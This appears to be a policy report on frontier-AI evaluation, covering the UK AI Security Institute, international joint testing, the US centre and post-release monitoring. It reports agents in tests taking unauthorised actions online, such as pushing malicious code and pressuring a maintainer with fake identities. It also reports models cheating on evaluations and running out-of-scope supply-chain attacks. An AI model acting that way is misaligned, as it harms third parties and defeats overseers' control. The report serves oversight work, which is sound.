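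The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *European Commission announces new Action Plan to confront cybersecurity challenges* explains that the Commission's July plan followed months of pressure from member states and other EU institutions, and that the temporary American ban had made the matter more urgent. The Commission acknowledged in the plan that most leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. The evaluation capacity planned for 2027 is meant to give providers the option of a European external evaluator. It would have to cover cybersecurity and could cover other risks, such as the misuse of biology. Providers could still choose a different evaluator under the current Code of Practice.

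The Commission and ENISA are also writing a "Blueprint", due by the end of 2026, for access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. It will propose criteria for deciding which European organisations should get access, and a way for providers to tell the EU early about restricted releases. It will include emergency plans in case a company or a foreign government withdraws access, as happened in June. The Blueprint will not create new obligations, so a provider could still refuse ENISA access to its next model.

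## The UK AI Security Institute as a public testing body

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release, with their developers' consent. It cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or fine anyone. Developers have still given it early access to many of their models, and it has published some of the most detailed results on the models' hacking abilities. In July 2026, AI agents in one of its tests acted without permission against real people on the internet.

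### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 the British government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. That November it turned the Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new body the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It also specified that the institute would not be a regulator, declare any system safe or be responsible for release decisions.

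AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had one AI researcher in June 2023, according to AISI. A year later the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, and by June 2026 it had over 100, compared with about 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit. AISI's leaders have worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. These links help AISI's findings reach people who can act on them, but also leave it closer to ministers and the industry than a fully independent body would be.

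AISI says it receives £66 million a year. Two months of that budget would more than cover the EU's €9 million safety tender. In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The government also set aside £40 million for a separate National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents caused by rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

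AISI says it pays recruits above normal civil service rates and offers them things few other public employers can, such as access to several unreleased frontier models and plenty of computing power. It has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

Other testers can use much of AISI's software without asking permission. In April 2024 the institute released Inspect, a program that gives a model tasks and tools and scores its answers. The institute has since released dozens of tests, software for isolating AI agents from other computers, and programs that help evaluators read long records of what an agent did. A new European laboratory could start with these tools but would still need secret tests of its own.

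### How a test before release works

AISI described its procedure in October 2024 in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It called parts of the procedure a pilot, so some details may have changed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign one with AISI and its American counterpart, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). AISI also has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It focuses on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones.

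Before they receive the model, AISI's researchers write down the tasks, the scoring method and the kind of conclusion they expect to draw. Senior staff review this plan and a draft of the final report. AISI compares the planning to preregistration, the scientific practice of fixing a study's design before seeing the data. Planning ahead saves time when a release is near and makes it harder to change the research question after seeing the results. The researchers do not fix the exact prompts in advance, because they have to adapt them to the model.

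AISI asks for the version of the model that customers will get and a helpful-only version. It also wants to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further and talk regularly to the company's own testers about their results. This is more than the black-box access (AL1) that Charnock and colleagues treat as the minimum. In return, AISI restricts information about each test to a named list of staff and uses code names for the company and the exercise. To protect its own secrets, it may ask the company not to log the test questions.

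The tests come in three tiers. A worrying or surprising result in one tier leads to the next.

| Tier | Methods | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Automated tests across many subjects | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| 2, standard | Elicitation designed for the model, new attacks on its safeguards, some expert red-teaming | 1–2 weeks |
| 3, elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes with a human uplift study | Several weeks |

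The tiers spare AISI long examinations of unremarkable models. But a quick test could miss something that deeper tests would have caught, and AISI acknowledged that nobody yet knew how well results in one tier predict results in the next. Testing a model in all three tiers could easily take more than the 20 business days suggested in the Code of Practice. To gain time, AISI was considering doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar version of each model. It would then have to show that the results also held for the version on sale.

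AISI aims to report its findings to the developer before release so that the developer can strengthen its safeguards, but the developer still decides whether and when to release the model. OpenAI says its work with the two governments has led to better protection against biological misuse and faster repair of security flaws. The findings also go to British national security bodies and foreign governments, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

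AISI publishes only part of this work. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted two detailed published evaluations, although AISI had tested 22 models. AISI has published more since then, including results for Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. But its findings on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks came out on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. Some secrecy is necessary, particularly about weapons, but it means that outsiders cannot infer anything when AISI publishes nothing about a model.

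### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI's best-known tests take place on cyber ranges, where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts in May.

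The April result shows that the model could carry out a long attack on a small, weakly defended network without human help, but not that it could do the same to a well-protected company. The range had no defenders and few defensive tools, and the model started with access to the network and faced no penalty for triggering alarms. However, AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving as it approached that limit, so a criminal with a bigger budget might have succeeded more often.

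The rise from 3 successes to 6 is weak evidence of improvement, because two versions with the same true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes in ten attempts each about a quarter of the time. Results on a second range, a simulated industrial control system called Cooling Tower, were more informative. The newer version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had solved it before, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The April version had got stuck on the ordinary office computers in that range, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

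These results left AISI with no unsolved range, so it spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted route through them. AISI expected it to defeat every model released in 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December the institute announced that two models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

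Twelve successes in twelve attempts are unlikely to be luck, but the conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration error let the models start further inside it than AISI intended. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had helped review the network's design, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but it also told British organisations to reassess their defences immediately. Few private evaluators could have had a national security agency check their test and act on the result the same day.

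Evaluators also have to examine how a model succeeded. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had tried to cheat in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and AISI's monitoring may have missed some cases. If a model finds the answer through a fault in the test, its score will exaggerate its hacking skill, although the cheating is a useful finding about how the model behaves.

### When the tester lost control

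Later that month, AISI compared two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block hacking requests. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

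In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions had caused real harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The figures are a poor estimate of how often agents would take unsanctioned actions elsewhere. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) contained such actions, but most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. It is also unclear when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

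The agents did not break out of AISI's sandbox, the isolated environment in which they ran, as Scientific American also reported. They used the internet connection that AISI had given them. Several decisions and mistakes by AISI contributed:

- The instructions named the networks that the agents could attack and some systems that were off limits, but did not explain how they could use the internet, according to OpenAI.
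- In some runs, a configuration error made the agent believe that it could not complete the task within the rules. Agents also misbehaved in some runs without this error.
- Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the agents as they worked. General security monitoring noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began.

AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of that alert. It later informed the affected parties and announced that it would work with METR on an independent review.

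The institute had earlier warnings. AISI says it had found in April that an agent in one of its sandboxes could work out which organisation was running the test and identify one of the people involved. In another evaluation, a model given a task that was accidentally impossible had run code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. AISI published that case on 21 July, four days before the more serious behaviour began. It later admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved.

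AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen, and more checks that each task can be solved as intended. It ran all the December tests with the internet off. The configuration error in those tests affected only the simulated network, but a similar mistake in the barrier separating the test environment from the outside could expose real systems.

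European testers will need the same precautions. The Commission can order a provider to stop logging what evaluators do with its model. The evaluators would then have to monitor the model themselves, with their own records, staff on call to stop a run, and a way to contact anyone the model might harm. Running a dangerous test therefore means paying for a security team as well as the researchers who design the test.

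### Testing the same behaviour in a simulation

Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI also tested whether the model would attack software outside the permitted scope, using a simulated internet so that no live system was at risk. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. GPT-6 Astra still completed such attacks occasionally after AISI clarified the limits in its instructions.

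GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. The model sometimes took this as approval, even when it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The rates may reflect skill as well as a tendency to break the rules, because they count completed attacks and a less capable model might attempt one and fail. The tested version also lacked the cyber classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity in the model it sells, so an ordinary customer would be much less likely to see an attack than the 29.2% rate would imply.

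The main uncertainty is whether GPT-6 Astra detected the simulation. If it did, this could have made the model more likely to attack, because nobody could be hurt, or less likely, because it was being tested. AISI concluded only that the model might behave this way outside a simulation. Tests on the live internet avoid some of this uncertainty but put real people at risk, so evaluators must give up some realism for safety.

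OpenAI's own tests were more reassuring. The company reported that, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings can be correct, because a model may behave better in everyday programming and worse when given a difficult hacking task. A customer who read only OpenAI's figures would not have known about the worse behaviour on hacking tasks.

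### What Europe could gain from a similar body

AISI has some advantages over evaluators hired under the Code of Practice. Taxpayers fund it, so it does not lose a client when it writes a critical report. It can design tests with help from intelligence and cybersecurity officials, and it can keep the same team working on successive models from several companies. It can also publish comparisons between competitors, which a company would be unlikely to pay for.

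AISI's main weakness is that it depends on developers for access. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from it before release, AISI had no legal remedy. It also had no power over the release of GPT-6 Astra, whatever it found. Dependence on developers' goodwill could also affect what AISI publishes, since a company that felt unfairly treated might withhold its next model. No public evidence shows that AISI has softened a finding for this reason, but this is difficult to check because AISI publishes selectively.

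A European institute would need several years to build a team comparable to AISI's, even with AISI's free software. It would also need to replace its tests constantly. AISI took five months to build its Zero Energy test, and two models solved it that same year.

### Separating testing from enforcement

Suppose a company's engineers discover two weeks before a release that a safety filter fails in long conversations. They can ask AISI to attack the filter and help repair it without risking a penalty. If the testers worked for the AI Office, their request could become evidence that the company had failed to reduce a systemic risk, and the company could be fined. Its lawyers would probably want to approve everything the engineers told the testers, and the engineers might not mention the problem until they had fixed it.

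Experience so far is consistent with this concern. Larger providers hesitated to share information with the AI Office in 2026, while AISI tested Mythos Preview months before any EU body could use a Mythos model. But AISI had more experience and established security procedures, and the Commission had not yet decided which body should receive such models. The companies may have trusted AISI for those reasons rather than because it had no power to punish them.

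Separating testing from enforcement also makes it easier for a tester to admit uncertainty. In 2024, AISI considered the science too immature for evaluators to certify a model as safe. An enforcer has to decide whether a company has broken the law, so it may feel pressure to present an ambiguous result as a clear one. A separate tester can also admit mistakes more freely. If the AI Office had run the July tests, it would have had to explain its own failure to contain a model while questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about theirs.

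One argument for combining testing and enforcement in one body is that companies may refuse voluntary tests when their models are most worrying, whereas the Commission can order access to models on the market. An enforcer can also act on what it finds. If a separate institute found a serious danger and the company ignored its advice, another authority would have to assess the evidence, and perhaps repeat the test, before it could restrict the model. Europe also has few people who can do this work, and two organisations would compete for them. Without its own testers, the AI Office would find it harder to recognise a weak safety report.

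Companies might be more candid with an enforcer than this comparison suggests. A company that expects the Commission to find a problem anyway has reason to report it early, particularly if the Commission treats cooperation as a sign of good faith. But this works only if the Commission can find problems that companies conceal, which again requires skilled testers.

Britain's experience cannot settle the matter, because AISI does not work alongside an authority with powers like the Commission's. The UK government leaves regulators to deal with AI mainly according to how people use it. Developers who share information with AISI therefore have less reason to fear that another British authority will use it against them.

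In the EU, a separate institute would not automatically keep what companies tell it confidential, because the Commission could use its power to request information to obtain the institute's report from the company. To encourage openness, the EU could promise not to use findings from voluntary tests as evidence for a fine, unless the company had hidden a serious danger. The Commission might then learn of an infringement that it could not punish without other evidence.

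An institute outside the AI Office could test models before release, with companies' agreement, and be required to warn the Office about severe dangers. If a company refused testing, the Commission could order an evaluation under Article 92 once the model was on the market. The Commission could appoint the institute's specialists to do this evaluation, but companies might then be less open with them in later voluntary tests. Using different people would protect that trust but require a second team.

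## Joint testing and shared findings between countries

European authorities could save time and money by using what other governments' testers find. Nine countries and the EU belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members have published the results of three joint tests. The members learned a good deal about testing methods but did not try to establish whether any model was safe to release. Members do not have to share confidential findings. Proposals for a stronger international body had produced no agreement by early December 2026.

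### The Network and what it can decide

The Network began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* from the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

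The AI Office represents the EU in the Network, and France also has its own seat. Members can agree on good practice and organise tests together. They cannot use the Network to make a developer hand over a model or delay a release, and its guidance is not binding on companies or the AI Office.

The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists basic principles that members agree on, such as deciding what a test is for before running it, reporting how uncertain the results are, and checking the records for faults. Members have not agreed on how free evaluators should be to depart from a standard report template. The AI Office would find foreign results easier to use if they all came in the same form.

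The Network completed its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), around the time of its July meeting in Seoul. It covers existing tests that a computer can score. It leaves out safeguard evaluations, propensity evaluations, human uplift studies and most of the special problems of testing AI agents, and gives no advice on interpreting results. A new evaluator could use it to learn how to run a benchmark properly, but would need other guidance for most of the tests that matter for frontier models. Members plan to cover agents next.

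### November 2024: one model, three institutes

In the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) used easy public tests because it aimed to compare methods.

Singapore's institute first scored the model at 89.9% on a set of school maths problems, while the American institute scored it at 96.4%, although both had shown it the same eight worked examples. They compared their code and records and found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different software to pick out the final number. A correct answer counts as wrong if the limit cuts it off too early or the software fails to pick out the right number. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

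On a reading test, the institutes chose different prompts on purpose:

| Institute | Worked examples | Instructions to the model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | 0 | Basic | 73.3 |
| US | 0 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

None of these scores is a mistake, but if a law set a threshold of 80, the same model would score above it in the American test and below it in the other two. An authority that receives a score from abroad therefore also needs the prompts, the settings and preferably the full records.

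### February 2025: ten languages

The next exercise tested whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. Singapore ran two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, and staff at the participating institutes judged the answers in languages they knew. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers found on average 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English. They did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of these acceptably.

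The institutes also used another language model to grade the answers. Its grades differed from those of the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, a language of southern India. Its most common error was to accept an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful advice.

Small differences between languages mean little, because the results came from a single run and some languages had only one reviewer. The scores can also make a model look safer than it is. Many Telugu answers counted as harmless because they had nothing to do with the question, and a model that understood Telugu better might have given harmful ones. For Europe, the main gap is that the exercise covered only two of the EU's 24 official languages, English and French.

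A separate part, led by the UK, tested Mistral Large's hacking skills with a public benchmark and one France had developed for its own use. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the members agreed on prompts in advance and used the British software Inspect, which made the results quicker to review than in November.

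### July 2025: AI agents

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on hacking.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task in the Singapore-led part. In some, the agent was asked to do something harmful, such as find a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to send private data to a stranger. The rest were innocent but easy to carry out unsafely, such as posting a list of messages when one of them contained a password.

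The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English, and that the two models' best results in any language were about 57% and 35%. Some conversational tests in the previous exercise produced scores of about 99%, so agents may be much harder to make safe than chatbots, though the models and tasks also differed. The pass rate also reflects more than safety, because an agent failed if it refused an innocent task and, on some tasks, if it could not work the tools.

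The UK, Australia and the AI Office ran the hacking tests on two open models and varied the settings. More randomness in word choice lowered one model's success rate and barely affected the other's. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. That finding should not guide tests of current models, since Claude Mythos Preview was still improving near a limit of 100 million tokens in 2026. The evaluators also found technical faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed, so some scores may have been too low.

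### Who did the work

Joint tests do not give every participant the ability to run such a test alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compared the members' roles and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran and scored them. The AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed. This gave it practical experience, but a supervisor also needs to design tests that developers haven't seen.

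The US did not take part in the July 2025 exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later exercise. Smaller groups have continued testing together. Singapore and South Korea followed up the agent tests with *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which examined how agents leak data during 12 routine office tasks. Two institutes can agree on a plan faster than ten, which may help when models change every few months.

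### The American centre

The US government's testing body belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It was first called the US AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These cover tests before and after release, and developers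 may supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

These agreements are voluntary. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argues that the centre is not independent of industry, and notes that the centre describes itself as industry's main point of contact in government.

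Its independence from politicians is also in doubt. In November the Associated Press said that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026)). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to 24-ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to suit technology companies, while others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

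The centre still issues guidance. In October, it and two American security agencies published ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that act outside their instructions, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. But Europe can learn little from tests whose results stay secret, unless the centre chooses to warn the AI Office about a model.

### One European laboratory or several

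Some EU member states have their own testers in addition to the AI Office. France set up its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) in 2025 by linking existing public bodies, including its cybersecurity agency and the measurement laboratory LNE. LNE is also part of the cyber consortium that works for the AI Office.

INESIA and the AI Office also meet in the Network. Both have written advice for its series on good practice, according to *What information should AI evaluators share?* by the Canadian government department ISED. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), INESIA recommends that evaluators with few resources first ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. The AI Board gives member states a more formal place to coordinate. At its November meeting,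 they exchanged experience on subjects such as AI literacy and market surveillance, according to Uuk's summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The summary does not mention joint tests of frontier models.

A single EU laboratory would need only one secure site and one agreement with each developer. Its staff could use the same tests to compare successive models. But it would have to hire experts in every risk, and a long vacancy in one team could leave the whole EU without a tester for that risk.

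If national institutes specialised, France might cover cyber offence while another country covered biological weapons. Each could recruit under its own rules and call on its own security services. National institutes could also test safeguards in the languages the joint exercises left out. But every additional site with access to a closed model would increase the risk of theft. Coordination would also be hard. If all 27 member states had an institute and each pair made its own arrangement, they would need 351 arrangements.

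Combining the two approaches looks better than using either alone. The EU evaluation capacity planned for 2027 could hold the closed models and run the tests, while national institutes could write tasks, supply language skills and analyse the records. Each institute should be able to rerun its own tests through a controlled connection, so that it avoids Kenya's position in the agent exercise and can check the AI Office's work.

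### Four depths of cooperation

| Depth | What partners do | Example so far | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared methods | Publish or exchange ways of testing | The Network's 2026 guidance | Classified or dangerous content |
| Joint tests | Test the same model together | The three exercises | Dependence on a partner's goodwill |
| Confidential results | Pass on unpublished findings | Britain's sharing of some findings with foreign governments | Trade secrets |
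| Mutual recognition | Accept a partner's result in place of one's own | None for frontier models | Different legal mandates |

Partners find it hardest to share the methods that matter most for security. Canada's AI safety institute favours openness but would withhold details of jailbreaks and test data related to weapons or cyber. A government may have built its best weapons tests from classified knowledge. It could tell a partner how it scored a model without revealing the tasks, but the partner could not then repeat the test.

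A partner with access to the model can withdraw from a joint test at any time. The American absence in July 2025 did little harm because the other members could run the models themselves. A joint test of an unreleased American model would be easier to disrupt, because the company could refuse to include a European partner or the US government could cut off foreign users, as it did with Mythos 5 in June.

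Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information that it obtains under the Act. The Commission may exchange such information with regulators in non-EU countries that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. Britain's AISI is not a regulator, so the Commission probably could not use this provision to send it a developer's secrets. AISI could send findings to the Commission without breaching Article 78, but its promises to the developer might prevent it from doing so.

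Mutual recognition would save the most work. The EU has mutual recognition agreements for some products, such as telecoms equipment, that let laboratories abroad test them against EU rules. Frontier models have no settled test, and the authorities have different jobs. The AI Office has to decide whether a provider has met its duties under European law. AISI looks for dangers and does not rule on compliance. The American centre concentrates on national security, so it might never test for harmful manipulation.

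*The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) makes the more modest proposal that every evaluation come with a standard summary of the model version, the evaluator's access, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, the statistics and the risks covered. A regulator in Tokyo, for example, could then decide for itself whether to rely on a European test or repeat it. The AI Office could start by requiring the summary in Model Reports.

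### A British finding that Brussels needs

Suppose AISI tests an American company's new model three weeks before release. AISI staff use a jailbreak to get the model to take over a simulated electricity network, and succeed in 6 of 10 attempts. The company adds a filter that AISI considers weak and keeps its planned release date in Britain and the EU.

AISI must first work out what it can tell the AI Office. Its agreement with the company may require the company's consent before AISI passes on details. If British intelligence officials helped design the test, parts of the report may be classified. The EU and Britain have had a legal channel for sharing classified information since 2021, under an agreement to protect each other's material, but the AI Office would need cleared staff and a secure place to read the report. AISI could avoid much of this by sending the Office a short warning to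 ask the company about jailbreaks and attacks on industrial equipment.

Before release, the Office could ask the company that question and request AISI's report. The company might reply that the Act does not yet cover the model. The Commission could start an evaluation as soon as the model is on sale.

The Commission could not adopt the British result, because only its own evaluation can justify an order to reduce the risk. If consultation and the access decision took 10 business days and the test took 20, the Commission would have its result six weeks after release. If AISI handed over its tasks, code and records, the Commission's evaluators might reproduce the main finding in 5 business days and finish three weeks after release. The British report could support an urgent ban if the Commission also had evidence of an infringement.

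AISI would risk losing access to a developer's next model if it helped partner governments. It could reduce this risk by stating in every agreement with developers that it will warn those governments about severe dangers. Some developers might refuse to sign, but those that signed would know the terms before they handed over a model.

### Proposals for a wider agreement

Several governments want an international body with a larger role than the Network's. Twenty countries, including Canada, Germany, Finland and Ireland, issued a joint statement at the United Nations on 22 September 2026. They proposed exploring an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models reach certain capabilities (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). President Trump rejected international control of AI in a speech the same day.

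Canada has the most specific proposal. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, called in September for a global "technology stability" body, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). It would be modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the new body would evaluate AI models before release and that he had discussed it with other G7 ministers (Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*).

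These two descriptions do not fit together well. A board like the financial one would need only a small staff to compare national rules and warn of common dangers. To test models before release, it would need secure computers, specialists, and access granted by developers or governments. If it relied on national institutes for the tests instead, it would face the same limits on sharing results as the Network's members.

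In November several civil society groups, including Pour Demain, asked EU leaders to support the Canadian board. On 3 December Solomon said the need had become more urgent but did not confirm that the board would be set up, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

The EU is also pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that the EU hopes the Democrats' victory in the American midterm elections will make an agreement easier to reach. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what AI legislation the new Congress, which takes office in January, will attempt.

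On 1 December, EU ministers meeting in Brussels called for closer international cooperation on AI safety and a global agreement. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which relays a Politico report, describes their differing priorities. Hungary's technology minister wanted the EU to speak with one voice and start negotiations. France's minister said Europe should help shape the rules, and Estonia's stressed propaganda and autonomous weapons. Poland asked for more investment, and Germany's minister said Europe needed to catch up in building advanced models. The article mentions no adopted text, negotiating mandate or timetable.

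## Monitoring after release and evaluators inside the laboratories

A test before release covers one version of a model, and companies keep changing their models afterwards. They also use new models internally before releasing them. The Code of Practice therefore requires signatories to monitor their models after release and to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Hungary wants the EU to send its own experts, who would have the power to stop a model's development.

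### What changes after a test

Suppose an evaluator finds in March that a model cannot break into a company's network. Several later changes could make this finding out of date:

- **Updates:** In April the developer retrains the model to write better code, which also makes it better at finding security flaws.
- **Tools:** In May customers can connect the model to a browser and let it work overnight. Its weights are the same, but it can now try hundreds of approaches instead of one.
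- **Scale:** By June millions of people use the model, and some of them find jailbreaks that no evaluator had thought of.
- **Internal use:** The developer's staff are already running the next model, with access to company systems and perhaps without the filters that customers face.

Internal use is the hardest of these for an outsider to monitor, because it has no customers who could notice and report problems. If an internal model attacks someone else's computers, the victim may discover it before anyone else does.

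### Signals and triggers for a new evaluation

A supervisor can't retest every model every week, so it needs signs that an earlier result no longer holds. The triggers in this table are examples and have no legal force.

| Signal | Possible trigger for a new evaluation | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents and near misses | A model enters a system without permission, even if it does no damage | The developer may not notice |
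| Changes in capability | A model solves a type of task that no earlier model could | Better prompting may explain the result |
| Safeguard failures | One jailbreak works for several kinds of dangerous request | Criminals keep their best jailbreaks secret |
| Usage data | Blocked hacking requests rise sharply, or hospitals begin to rely on the model | Logs contain private conversations |
| Loss of monitorability | The developer's monitors miss more planted misbehaviour than before | Planted cases may be easier to catch than real ones |

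The triggers have to allow for chance. On a set of 100 tasks, a rise from 60 successes to 66 could easily be luck, but a rise to 80 probably would not be.

Usage data can also overwhelm a small authority. Suppose a model has 10 million conversations a day, and ten of them involve a serious attack. A filter that catches nine of the ten, and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, produces about 10,000 false alarms a day. The AI Office's safety unit could not read them all, and users would have good reason to object if it tried. The unit would learn more from monthly totals, details of confirmed attacks and comparisons between companies.

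The Office already follows some of these signals. In November it presented a review of recent developments to the AI Act's Advisory Forum, a body that represents commercial and non-commercial interests. According to Uuk, the review covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

### What the Code requires after release

After release, signatories must gather information about what their models can do, what they tend to do and what effects they have. The Code's examples of suitable methods include anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find faults, searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse, and privacy-preserving analysis of usage logs. A signatory that builds products on its own model must also monitor the model in those products. But companies largely choose their own methods, so the Office may find it hard to compare their monitoring.

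A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code gives several examples:

- further training, new tools or more computing power have materially changed what the model can do;
- people use the model in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- better test methods have cast doubt on the earlier results.

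The reference to similar models is useful, because an accident at one company can oblige its competitors to look at their own models again.

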